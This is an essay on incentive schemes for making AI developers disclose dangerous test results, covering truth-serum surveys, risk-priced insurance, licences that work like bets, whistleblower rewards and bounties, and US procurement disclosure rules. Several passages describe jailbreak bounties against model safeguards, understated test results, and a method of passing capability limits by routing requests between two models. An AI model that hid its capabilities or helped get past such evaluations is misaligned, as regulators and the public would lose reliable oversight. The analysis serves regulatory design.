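Honesty is the first team's best choice if it expects the second to be honest. But the teams do far better if both ignore their results and report "clear", and neither gains by breaking that agreement. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the honest equilibrium may not be the one that pays best. It adds that the organizer must know the raters' starting beliefs and how they update them. Payments between raters make collusion easier. According to *It Takes Two* (2024), an agreement then only has to raise the group's total earnings, because members who gain can compensate those who lose.

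*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring method that doesn't require the organizer to know respondents' starting beliefs. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

Suppose a regulator asks 100 experts whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and how many of the experts they think will say yes. Thirty say yes, but the typical prediction was 15. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its typical predicted share, which is 0.69 for "yes" and −0.19 for "no". People tend to take their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and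 has the highest expected score if they answer truthfully.

This reasoning assumes that respondents start from similar beliefs and expect most others to be honest. Prelec's original version also needs many respondents. A group of respondents could agree to answer "no" but predict few "no" answers, which would make "no" look surprisingly common. A separate charge for inaccurate predictions makes this more costly but doesn't prevent it.

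Hidden findings pose a worse problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that peer prediction works only if one person's information is related to the information used to score their report. If only the developer has run the strong hacking test, outsiders' reports can't reveal that it is lying about the result. These methods are therefore better for combining the opinions of people with related evidence than for getting one company to disclose what only it knows.

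### Charging developers for risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum to set the price of compulsory government cover for AI disasters. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely the disasters were in a regular survey. For example, they might estimate the likelihood of a certain disaster within a certain time, given a model trained with a certain amount of computing power.

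Basing the fee on risk would improve on the American government's scheme for nuclear power, which charged for cover according to a plant's maximum output. That fee gave operators little reason to take more care once they had built the plant. Trout also argues that developers could reveal what their secret information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests that the government could either make the truth serum's payments large enough to outweigh the savings on the fee, or ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could still all agree to give low estimates, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, fine collusion heavily, and stop participants from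 surveying the experts just beforehand.

Averaging over many respondents reduces the incentive to lie. If a developer's answer is one of 100 with equal weight, understating the risk saves it a hundredth as much. In the earlier example, g falls from $500 million to $5 million, so a stake of $50 million is enough to limit the bias to five points. But averaging also gives the developer's private knowledge only a hundredth of the weight. Ignoring the developer's answer when setting its own fee would exclude that knowledge from the fee entirely, and the developer might exaggerate to raise its competitors' fees.

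Under a fee based on computing power, a developer with an alarming test result would also pay about as much as a rival with an equally large but harmless model. The survey can therefore help price the general risk of large training runs, but it would do little to uncover a particular finding. Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing, though the available studies are consistent with the theory. Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes and relying on insurers to enforce minimum safety measures.

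### Licences that work like bets

A licence can also make a developer bet on its own model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that sees only a model's test results. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn depending on those results. The regulator wants every provider to expect a profit and enter if its model is acceptable, and to expect a loss and stay out otherwise.

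Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of safety tests and the entry fee is $15 million. Under one licence that fits Singh and colleagues' formula, the provider's permitted earnings start at $15 million, rise by 10% with each pass and fall by 90% with each failure.

| Model's true pass rate | Expected earnings after ten tests |
|---|---|
| 80% | $5.2 million |
| 90% | $15 million |
| 99% | $35.5 million |

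A provider that knows its model passes only 80% of the tests expects to lose most of its fee, so it does not take part, and no one has to prove that the model is bad. In an experiment with image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds, the fee was 15 units and the maximum earnings were 250. The acceptable model earned the maximum, while the one that relied too heavily on image backgrounds earned less than the fee.

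Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can sort providers perfectly only if the unacceptable patterns of results form a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A random mixture of unacceptable models must therefore also count as unacceptable. Otherwise, a provider can pass by switching between bad models. In one simulation, the regulator banned three patterns of results. A provider that drew equally from all three got a licence when the regulator compared its results with each banned pattern separately, but not when the regulator also banned mixtures.

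A developer can pass a checklist of separate limits by combining models that would each fail it. Suppose a regulator allows a model to succeed at no more than 6% of hacking tasks and 6% of biology tasks. One model succeeds at 10% of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to one of them with equal probability succeeds at 5% of each and passes. An attacker who keeps sending hacking requests will still reach the model that is better at hacking about half the time.

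The regulator could ban every such mixture, but it would also reject a single model that actually succeeded at 5% of each. It could instead limit a weighted average of the two rates, which avoids the mathematical problem but lets a developer offset greater hacking ability with weaker biology ability. The scheme also assumes that providers know how good their models are and need a licence to profit from them. A developer that uses a dangerous model only internally could avoid the bet.

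### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Developers may also overstate a risk to advertise how advanced their model is, persuade a government to restrict competitors or make a rival slow down. The bias formula also applies to overstatement. If a developer gains $1 million for each extra percentage point of risk that others believe, g is $100 million, and the developer will overstate the risk by 5 percentage points when S is $1 billion and others always check.

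*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a laboratory selects evidence to make a warning look more severe, it can undermine trust in everything it shares. The laboratories can also get stuck requiring very strong evidence before they act, because each fears losing its place in the race, and then even a compelling warning fails to start a joint safety effort.

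A warning is most credible in this model when the rival can nearly verify it. Under the bias formula, if others can check only 5% of warnings, the developer in the example gains by overstating the risk by as much as 100 points, so its warnings are worthless. The bias falls to about 6 points if they can check 80%. However, a rival that can nearly verify a warning probably already knows much of what it contains, so the most credible warnings may also be the least informative.

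In Ding's model, rewards for warnings can intensify a race even though laboratories can't exaggerate. In one numerical example, where an advanced laboratory loses 3 units if its rival speeds up, accident risk is lowest when the reward for warning is about 1.7 units. If the reward exceeds 4.2 units, an accident is more likely than if nobody could issue public warnings.

Some dangers are much easier to verify than others. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it sent details of unpatched flaws to the software's owners through coordinated disclosure, so they could check whether the flaws were real. A warning that a model can help make a biological weapon is harder to confirm, because nobody can safely test it by building the weapon.

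## Paying insiders and outsiders to reveal what a developer hides

A developer that hides a finding depends on its staff to keep quiet. The engineers who ran the test know the result, and so do their managers, whoever approves the release, and probably some lawyers. A government can pay these people to come forward, as the United States already does in fraud cases. It can also pay a *bounty* to outsiders who show that a model can do something its developer didn't report. A more radical scheme, the *fine-insured bounty*, would pay the reward out of the developer's fine and require the developer to carry insurance that covers the fine.

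Insiders and outsiders can reveal different things. If a model broke into seven test networks and the company reported only one, an employee can reveal the rest. An employee has much less to reveal if the company only ran a weak test, but an outsider with access to the released model can run a stronger one. Outsiders are of little use if the developer doesn't release the model.

### How many people have to stay silent

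Suppose 30 people know of a finding, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^30, or 55%, so the finding comes out 45% of the time. With n people who each report with probability q, the detection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The table shows how this changes the fine needed to deter concealment when disclosure costs $500 million, reporting carries no penalty, and nobody else can discover the finding.

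| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance the finding comes out | Smallest effective fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | $4.7 billion |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | $1.7 billion |
| 30 | 2% | 45% | $600 million |
| 30 | 5% | 79% | $137 million |

A reward that raised each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 5% would cut the necessary fine by more than three-quarters. But a developer could respond by telling only five people about the dangerous capability, which would more than cancel the reward's effect. Such secrecy would also prevent engineers who weren't told about the danger from building safeguards against it.

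The 45% figure is probably too high, because colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same managers, hold shares in the same company and hear the same arguments that the result means little. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever report, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of doing so. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the chance that anyone reports the finding falls to 35%. If all 30 people always made the same choice, it would be 2%.

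People may also wait for somebody else to take the risk of reporting. If doubling the number who know halves each person's chance of reporting, 60 people are no more likely to expose the finding than 30. One person who speaks up may encourage others, but by then the finding has already been exposed.

### The record of rewards in fraud cases

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the federal government's behalf for defrauding it. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. A company that loses owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the person who sued typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits that year, while the government opened 401 investigations. Private suits, including earlier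 ones, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments, one of them for $1.6 billion, that are under appeal and on which the government has not yet recovered anything.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays for information instead of letting the informant sue. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal year 2026, or about $2.4 million each.

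But potential informants can't rely on being paid. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided that quarter. In 2025, one successful informant received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the wrongdoer.

Large totals show that rewards attract reports, but some of those frauds might have come to light anyway. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked at who revealed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In the 2007 version of the paper, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%. In a later count of 216 cases, described in Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors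 of Fraud* (2010), employees revealed 17%, still more than any other group.

The comparison between industries is better evidence about the effect of money. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds, so none of these percentages is the probability that a fraud is detected.

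*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) better isolates the effect of money. Some appeals courts had issued rulings that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative, for example by increasing the damages that counted toward a reward, and the study compares suits in the affected districts with suits elsewhere. It covered about 1,600 employees who sued between 1994 and 2012, according to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*. Larger incentives led to more suits and longer investigations, and the government joined a larger share of the suits. That share should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims.

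Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee suggesting that rewards can also help deter fraud at companies subject to state reward laws or the SEC program.

Fraud usually leaves money to recover and share with the whistleblower, whereas a finding that an AI developer hides may cause no loss until an attack. The False Claims Act could apply to a developer that lied to obtain a government contract, and some contractors have a separate duty to disclose wrongdoing. But for a model sold only to private customers, lawmakers would have to create a penalty for concealment before an employee could receive a share of it.

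### What AI employees can rely on

AI laws protect some employees who report dangers, but they don't pay them. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the state's Attorney General, among others, if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel. An engineer outside the safety team who sees an alarming result doesn't get this protection and must rely on more general employment law.

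Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. In both places, reporting that the company lied about a test is safer than reporting that a truthful test result is frightening.

The US has no equivalent federal law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mainly criticizes existing protections for private-sector workers because they generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing, which exclude most AI safety warnings. A Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would ban retaliation against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". It would protect disclosure of a "substantial and specific" danger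 even when no law had been broken. An employee could then report that a model had broken into seven of ten test networks without first having to decide whether that ability might cause more than 50 deaths.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee that month. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, Congress has to pass the defense bill, so the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment was still pending in August.

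Protection after the fact is limited because retaliation is hard to prove, and better drafting can't fully fix that. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who watched the dispute may have decided not to raise their own concerns. A reward avoids the need to prove why the company fired somebody, because it depends only on whether the report was true.

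Confidentiality agreements can silence people who have already left. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill as an answer to such agreements. A law can make them unenforceable against anyone who reports to the government, and the SEC already forbids companies from obstructing reports to it. Employees who don't know this will still obey the contract, so developers should have to state in the contract which reports it can't prevent.

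Kokotajlo's shares also indicate how large a reward would have to be. Suppose an employee stands to lose $3 million in shares and future salary, and thinks a report has a 20% chance of ending in a payment. The reward has to be at least $15 million. That is only 2.5% of a $600 million concealment penalty. But the state AI laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and 30% of that is $300,000. A fine of exactly $1 million would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules. Until fines rise, a reward for AI employees would have to be a fixed sum from a public fund.

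Some people will speak out without being paid. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's warning was about the race to build more powerful AI and didn't depend on secret test results. By contrast, the OpenAI employees whose security concerns the company reportedly ignored before the Hugging Face attack had specific information that a regulator could use. The public learned of it about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

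### Bounties for outsiders

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to strangers who find security flaws, and AI developers have extended the practice to their models' safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for similar methods of defeating its safeguards.

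These bounty programs help a developer fix its model, but they do little to reveal findings the developer hides. They pay people for getting past a safeguard, not for showing that the model is more capable than its developer has said. The developer also chooses what counts as a success and can make participants sign a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI did, so it could run a generous program and still keep every alarming result to itself.

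A government could instead pay outsiders who get a better result from a model than its developer published. If a developer reports one success in ten test networks and an outside team breaks into seven with the same budget, an official tester would repeat the attempt, pay the team and examine why the developer's score was so low. This is one of the few incentives that directly counter underelicitation, because the bounty is easier to win when the developer's test is weaker. The developer's fine should exceed the bounty. Otherwise, the developer could publish a low score on purpose and have a friend collect the money.

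Rewards would have to be much larger than they are now. If a serious attempt costs a team $40,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the team needs an $800,000 bounty to break even on average. At the same odds, a $25,000 bounty justifies spending at most $1,250.

Outside researchers also need permission to test models, because a developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to draw out dangerous behavior. A researcher who tries anyway can lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. It also proposes a technical safe harbor, which protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers could let universities or other independent bodies decide who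 qualifies, so that developers couldn't favor friendly researchers over critics.

But a developer can waive only its own claims. It can't stop a prosecutor from charging the researcher with hacking, or another company from suing if the researcher's test damages its computers. A developer can also easily withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing result, which is a good reason to put the promise into law.

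Paying people to draw dangerous material out of a model can put that material in their hands. The winner of a biological-weapons bounty may end up with instructions that no one should have, and unsuccessful contestants may learn something too. Contests can reduce this risk by admitting only vetted people, using questions that stand in for the harmful task, and running the model on a system that prevents anyone from copying its answers. Contestants could also forfeit the reward if they keep or publish what they found. For hacking, sealed test networks provide most of the evidence without a real victim. For biology, the safest questions may reveal the least about what the model can do. Open contests therefore suit hacking better, while a small vetted group is better for biology.

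### Fines that pay the finder

*Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarizes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for a complete legal system based on bounties. Nearly every crime would carry a fine, everyone would need insurance that can pay it, and private bounty hunters would detect and prosecute offenders. Hanson would set each fine at the harm that one more crime of that type does to society, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement.

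For example, suppose hiding a finding adds a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $500 million. With a 30% detection probability, the fine would be about $1.67 billion before enforcement costs. The earlier condition for deterring concealment gave $1.17 billion at the same detection probability because it was based only on what the developer would save by keeping quiet. Hanson's formula instead bases the fine on the expected harm to others, but a regulator would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

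*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies the idea to AI through an imaginary Arkansas law, under which anyone guilty of working to advance AI pays $1,000 to whoever turned them in. The essay's narrator wouldn't join an AI laboratory under this law, since each coworker is another person who might report the whole staff and collect $1,000 for each member. People who turned themselves in would pay the fine to themselves, so confessing would cost them nothing.

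The essay's law punishes AI research itself, but the same mechanism could punish only the concealment of findings. It would also make it expensive for a developer to buy silence. Suppose exposure would cost a developer $1.1 billion in fines and disclosure costs, and the first person to report receives $60 million. The developer could profitably pay one employee more than $60 million to keep quiet. If 30 people know, paying them all would cost at least $1.8 billion, more than exposure would. With 18 people or fewer, paying for silence could still cost less than exposure, though each person could return for more money, and the payments would be evidence.

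Insurance is supposed to cover fines that are too large for a small company to pay. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the scheme for technologies that could end civilization, points out that few start-ups can leave tens of millions of dollars idle in case a bounty hunter catches them. An insurer that would have to pay the fine has good reason to inspect the developer's tests before selling a policy.

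If the insurer discovers after selling the policy that the developer is hiding a finding, it saves money by keeping the secret too. A scheme would therefore have to let the insurer escape the fine by reporting promptly, or at least make it cheaper for the developer to confess. Such insurance also faces a legal obstacle, because many jurisdictions, including California, don't let insurers cover deliberate wrongdoing, and concealing a known danger is deliberate by definition.

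Extinction Bounties limits its proposal to extreme dangers partly because its promoters think such enforcement is too strong for everyday life. Bounty hunters with millions of dollars at stake might hack into a laboratory for evidence or offer staff a share of the reward for stolen files. Refusing to pay for illegally obtained evidence would remove much of that temptation, but employees would still need to be able to give a regulator the records they see in their ordinary work. No country has tried the full scheme, so predictions of its benefits are based on theory and the record of more modest rewards.

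### False reports, delay and distrust

Rewards attract bad reports as well as good ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) reports that only 30% of the False Claims Act suits it examined ended in a settlement, and raises the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But Dyck and colleagues found in 2007 that rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. The later finding that larger incentives raised the share of suits the government joined also suggests that the problem is manageable.

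False reports should be easier to handle in AI because there are few companies and a regulator can often use test logs to determine whether a report is true. If a developer has 2,000 technical staff and each has a 1% chance a year of making a mistaken report, the regulator would have to check about 20 mistaken reports a year. Disputes over how to interpret a result are harder to resolve, so rewards, like fines, should depend only on whether facts were omitted or falsified.

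A reward based on the size of the wrong can also tempt an informant to wait. Under the False Claims Act, a longer fraud usually means larger damages and so a larger reward. The SEC discourages delay by reducing awards, and reduced eight for this reason in 2025. Paying only the first person to report can also discourage delay when several people know. Suppose an employee can collect $10 million now or $15 million in a year. If 29 colleagues also know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting during that year, the employee has a 56% chance of still being first, so waiting is worth about $8.4 million. If no one else knows, the employee would do better to wait. A year's delay in reporting an AI finding could be disastrous, so the reward should shrink with every month the employee has known.

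The person with the best evidence may have helped to hide it. Refusing to pay such people would protect the developer, because the managers who ordered the concealment would have no reason to confess. But paying them in full would reward them for creating the problem. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A reduced award seems right for a junior engineer who followed an order to delete a log, but too generous for the executive who gave the order.

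Companies' main objection is that rewards damage trust at work. An employee who could earn millions from the government may not warn a manager who could fix the problem in a day, and managers may stop discussing bad results in writing. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), which argues for business, would limit the reward to 10% for anyone who sues without first using the company's internal reporting system. It would also cap every award at $15 million. It calculates that this cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years.

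Heese and colleagues found that only half of the whistleblowers in their sample had reported internally before they contacted the regulator. Employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. An employee who goes straight to the government may therefore have judged correctly that the company would handle an internal report badly. At an AI developer, an internal warning could also give a dishonest manager time to delete the test logs.

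The SEC's approach is better than penalizing employees who report outside the company. It doesn't require internal reporting but may pay more to whistleblowers who also report internally. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had received it on the date of the internal report. An AI program would need a much shorter period, perhaps a week for a model already on sale.

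The Institute for Legal Reform also objects that employees can pursue a reward after the company has already told the government the facts. For AI, there is a good case for ending the reward once the developer has fully reported the finding. The developer would then know that it could lose the lower penalty for self-reporting if any of 30 people reported first, and those people would know that they could get no reward if the developer did. If the developer's report left out four of the seven break-ins, the reward for revealing those four should remain.

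## What government procurement rules show about forced disclosure

A defense contractor knows much more about its own costs and misconduct than the government that pays it, just as an AI developer knows more about its own test results. The United States has tried three ways to get this information from contractors. Congress makes them certify the cost data behind certain prices. In 1986 the Defense Department began inviting them to report their own fraud in return for gentler treatment, and in 2008 the government required such reports.

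### Certifying the facts behind a price

An agency that expects only one bid can't compare prices to tell whether the bidder is overcharging. The Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act, formerly the Truth in Negotiations Act, therefore requires the bidder on a large contract to hand over its cost data and certify that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the data are accurate, complete and current. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines the data to include all facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation significantly. This covers the facts behind a contractor's judgments but not the judgments themselves. For example, a contractor need not certify its opinion that steel will cost 8% more next year, but it must hand over the steel suppliers' quotations behind that opinion.

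If the data were wrong, incomplete or out of date, the government cuts the price by the amount the defect added and charges interest. A contractor that knew about the defect pays twice the overcharge. If a lie adds $10 million to the price, a contractor that is caught owes $20 million, before interest, so lying is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 50%. Triple damages under the False Claims Act lower that threshold to about 33%. A contractor that made an honest mistake only returns the $10 million with interest, so it has little reason to look hard for errors in its own favor.

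Under the U.S. Code, a contractor also can't avoid the price cut by arguing that it was the only supplier and would have got the same price anyway, or that the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) should have noticed the error. But it can avoid the cut by showing that the government did not rely on the data.

Far fewer contracts now require certification. The threshold rose from $750,000 for contracts made before July 2018 to $2.5 million by 2026, and Congress raised it to $10 million for contracts made after June 30, 2026. Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that older contracts keep the old threshold, so both will apply for years. Contracting officers can still ask for uncertified data on smaller contracts. The change covers civilian as well as military purchases, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*,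 which welcomes the wider reforms for lowering the barrier to entry for technology companies. The act also exempts commercial products and services, which would probably include an AI model that a developer sells to everyone on similar terms.

### Inviting contractors to confess

Under the Defense Department's Voluntary Disclosure Program, a contractor that found possible fraud could report it to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. According to GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, the inspector general decided whether the report qualified, arranged a standard agreement with the contractor, and passed the case to criminal investigators and the Justice Department. The contractor usually investigated itself first, and officials then checked its work. The contractor could expect to pay less than triple damages, and the government would wait until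 the investigation was over before deciding whether to suspend it from federal contracts.

Between 1986 and September 1994, 138 contractors made 325 disclosures. Annual disclosures peaked at 58 in fiscal year 1988 and fell to 25 by 1994. The department credited the program with recovering $290 million, about 17% of its reported recoveries from procurement fraud. GAO considered this figure inflated, partly because it included $75 million that one contractor had billed too early and that the department later paid in full. Of the 129 closed cases, 52 brought in no money.

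The program was also slow. Closed cases had taken an average of 2.8 years, about half of that on the government's own investigation. The department's program manager told GAO that investigators weren't sending in the required progress reports and that new cases took priority over open ones. An AI developer would probably replace its model several times while waiting that long for an answer.

Officials also disagreed about who deserved leniency. The program's rules excluded contractors that confessed because they expected to be caught soon, but the Justice Department believed that the Defense Department had admitted some of them anyway. Contractors' cooperation varied too. One company official destroyed records related to a disclosure and went to jail, and the government barred the company from contracts. Another contractor refused to hand over documents until the inspector general issued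 a subpoena. Officials considered removing it from the program but didn't.

### Making disclosure compulsory

In 1995 the Justice Department told GAO that the voluntary disclosure program was "remarkably effective" in encouraging business honesty. In May 2007 the department asked for a compulsory rule because, in its experience, few companies had reported fraud voluntarily. Contractors replied that the number of disclosures might have fallen because there was less fraud, or because they were settling problems directly with contracting officers. The two councils that write federal purchasing rules were not persuaded. Their response in the Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008), cites the significant number of violations that the government was still prosecuting and that no contractor had disclosed. These cases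 are better evidence of underreporting than the drop in disclosures, because they involve fraud that contractors could have reported but didn't.

Congress passed a supporting law in June 2008, and the rule took effect that December. The law covered contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days. A separate provision that regulators can adjust now sets the dollar threshold.

The duty works as follows under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021):

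1. Somebody at the contractor finds signs of fraud, bribery, a conflict of interest or an illegal gift connected with the contract, or of a civil violation of the False Claims Act.
2. The contractor examines the evidence far enough to decide whether it is credible.
3. If it is, the contractor reports it in writing to the agency's inspector general and sends the contracting officer a copy.
4. The contractor identifies the people responsible and gives investigators documents and access to staff. It doesn't have to give up its lawyers' confidential advice.
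5. If a senior manager knowingly failed to report in time, the government can suspend the company from federal contracts or impose *debarment*, a longer exclusion.

The duty to disclose lasts until three years after the final payment. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.1003 Requirements*, the government can debar a contractor for staying silent even when the contract is too small to include the clause.

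The draft rule would have required contractors to report whenever they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had committed a crime. Companies warned that they would report every suspicion to be safe, so the councils adopted "credible evidence", a higher standard that gives a contractor time for a preliminary look. They also rejected a fixed deadline of 30 days because it was unclear when the 30 days would begin. As a result, the contractor largely controls when its duty to report starts. A deadline for AI developers that runs from the date of the test result would avoid this problem.

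One commenter objected that a contractor that stays silent may escape punishment, while one that reports its crime will probably still be punished. The councils answered that contractors would still get credit for disclosure, because neither the purchasing rules nor the federal sentencing guidelines limit that credit to voluntary reports. Lawmakers regulating AI should also give credit for required reports, rather than copy the EPA Audit Policy, which excludes violations that companies find through required checks.

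Some contractors preferred the Justice Department's antitrust program, under which the first company to report a price-fixing conspiracy gets immunity. The councils replied that this incentive doesn't apply to procurement fraud. A cartel member has to worry that another member will confess first, but a contractor that cheats alone doesn't. A developer with a secret test result is in the same position as that contractor, unless its own employees can collect a reward for reporting it.

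The disclosure duty has so far survived the current rewrite of federal purchasing rules. The version proposed in June 2026 keeps the requirements for a contractor code of conduct, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) calls the changes to that part of the rules primarily stylistic. It also describes a plan to review periodically whether to let requirements expire if no statute or executive order mandates them. Such a review could affect the disclosure duty, because commenters pointed out in 2008 that the statute did not mention reporting False Claims Act violations or debarment for failing to report.

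### What the counts cannot show

The best evidence that mandatory disclosure works came from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites and had already required disclosure in its contracts. Its inspector general reported that contractors disclosed more wrongdoing and did so earlier. Critics replied that the office was using the clause to pursue matters as small as employees leaving work early. Both accounts could be true, since a duty to report can bring in serious cases as well as trivial ones.

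The number of disclosures depends on both how many violations contractors commit and what share they disclose, so a rise or fall in that number doesn't show whether a rule has worked. Officials receive 50 reports if contractors commit 1,000 violations and disclose 5% of them, or if they commit 500 and disclose 10%. Recoveries are also hard to interpret, because honest pricing and weak auditing both reduce them.

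GAO found that 48 of the 100 largest defense contractors had made at least one disclosure, compared with 90 of the more than 32,000 others. This gap doesn't show that companies that depend on the government are more honest with it, because the largest contractors also did far more business. They made 68% of the disclosures, and in 1985 a group of 100 contractors had received 70% of the Defense Department's contract money. Per dollar of business, the large contractors were about as forthcoming as everyone else. GAO also found errors in the department's data and could not see many of the case files.

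### Letting suppliers reveal their costs by choosing

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed an alternative to asking suppliers about their costs. The government offers a choice of contracts, as with the quick and slow licences described earlier. High-cost and low-cost suppliers prefer different contracts, so each supplier's choice reveals which kind it is.

Suppose a supplier is equally likely to have low costs ($80 million) or high costs ($100 million). Either way, it can save $10 million by managing the work more carefully, but its managers would want $4 million in return for the extra effort, which never appears in the accounts. The government can check what the supplier spends, but not whether it could have spent less.

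| What the government offers | Low-cost supplier's gain | High-cost supplier's gain | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed price of $94 million | $20 million | $0 | $94 million |
| Repayment of actual costs | $0 | $0 | $90 million |
| A choice between a fixed price of $75 million and repayment of actual costs | $1 million | $0 | $87.5 million |

If the government offers only a fixed price, it has to offer $94 million or the high-cost supplier will refuse the work, and the low-cost supplier then gets a $20 million windfall. Repaying actual costs avoids that windfall but gives neither supplier a reason to cut costs. If the government instead offers a choice between repayment and a fixed price of $75 million, the low-cost supplier takes the fixed price, cuts its costs and gains $1 million. The high-cost supplier would lose $19 million at that price, so it chooses repayment, and neither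 has to certify whether its costs are high or low.

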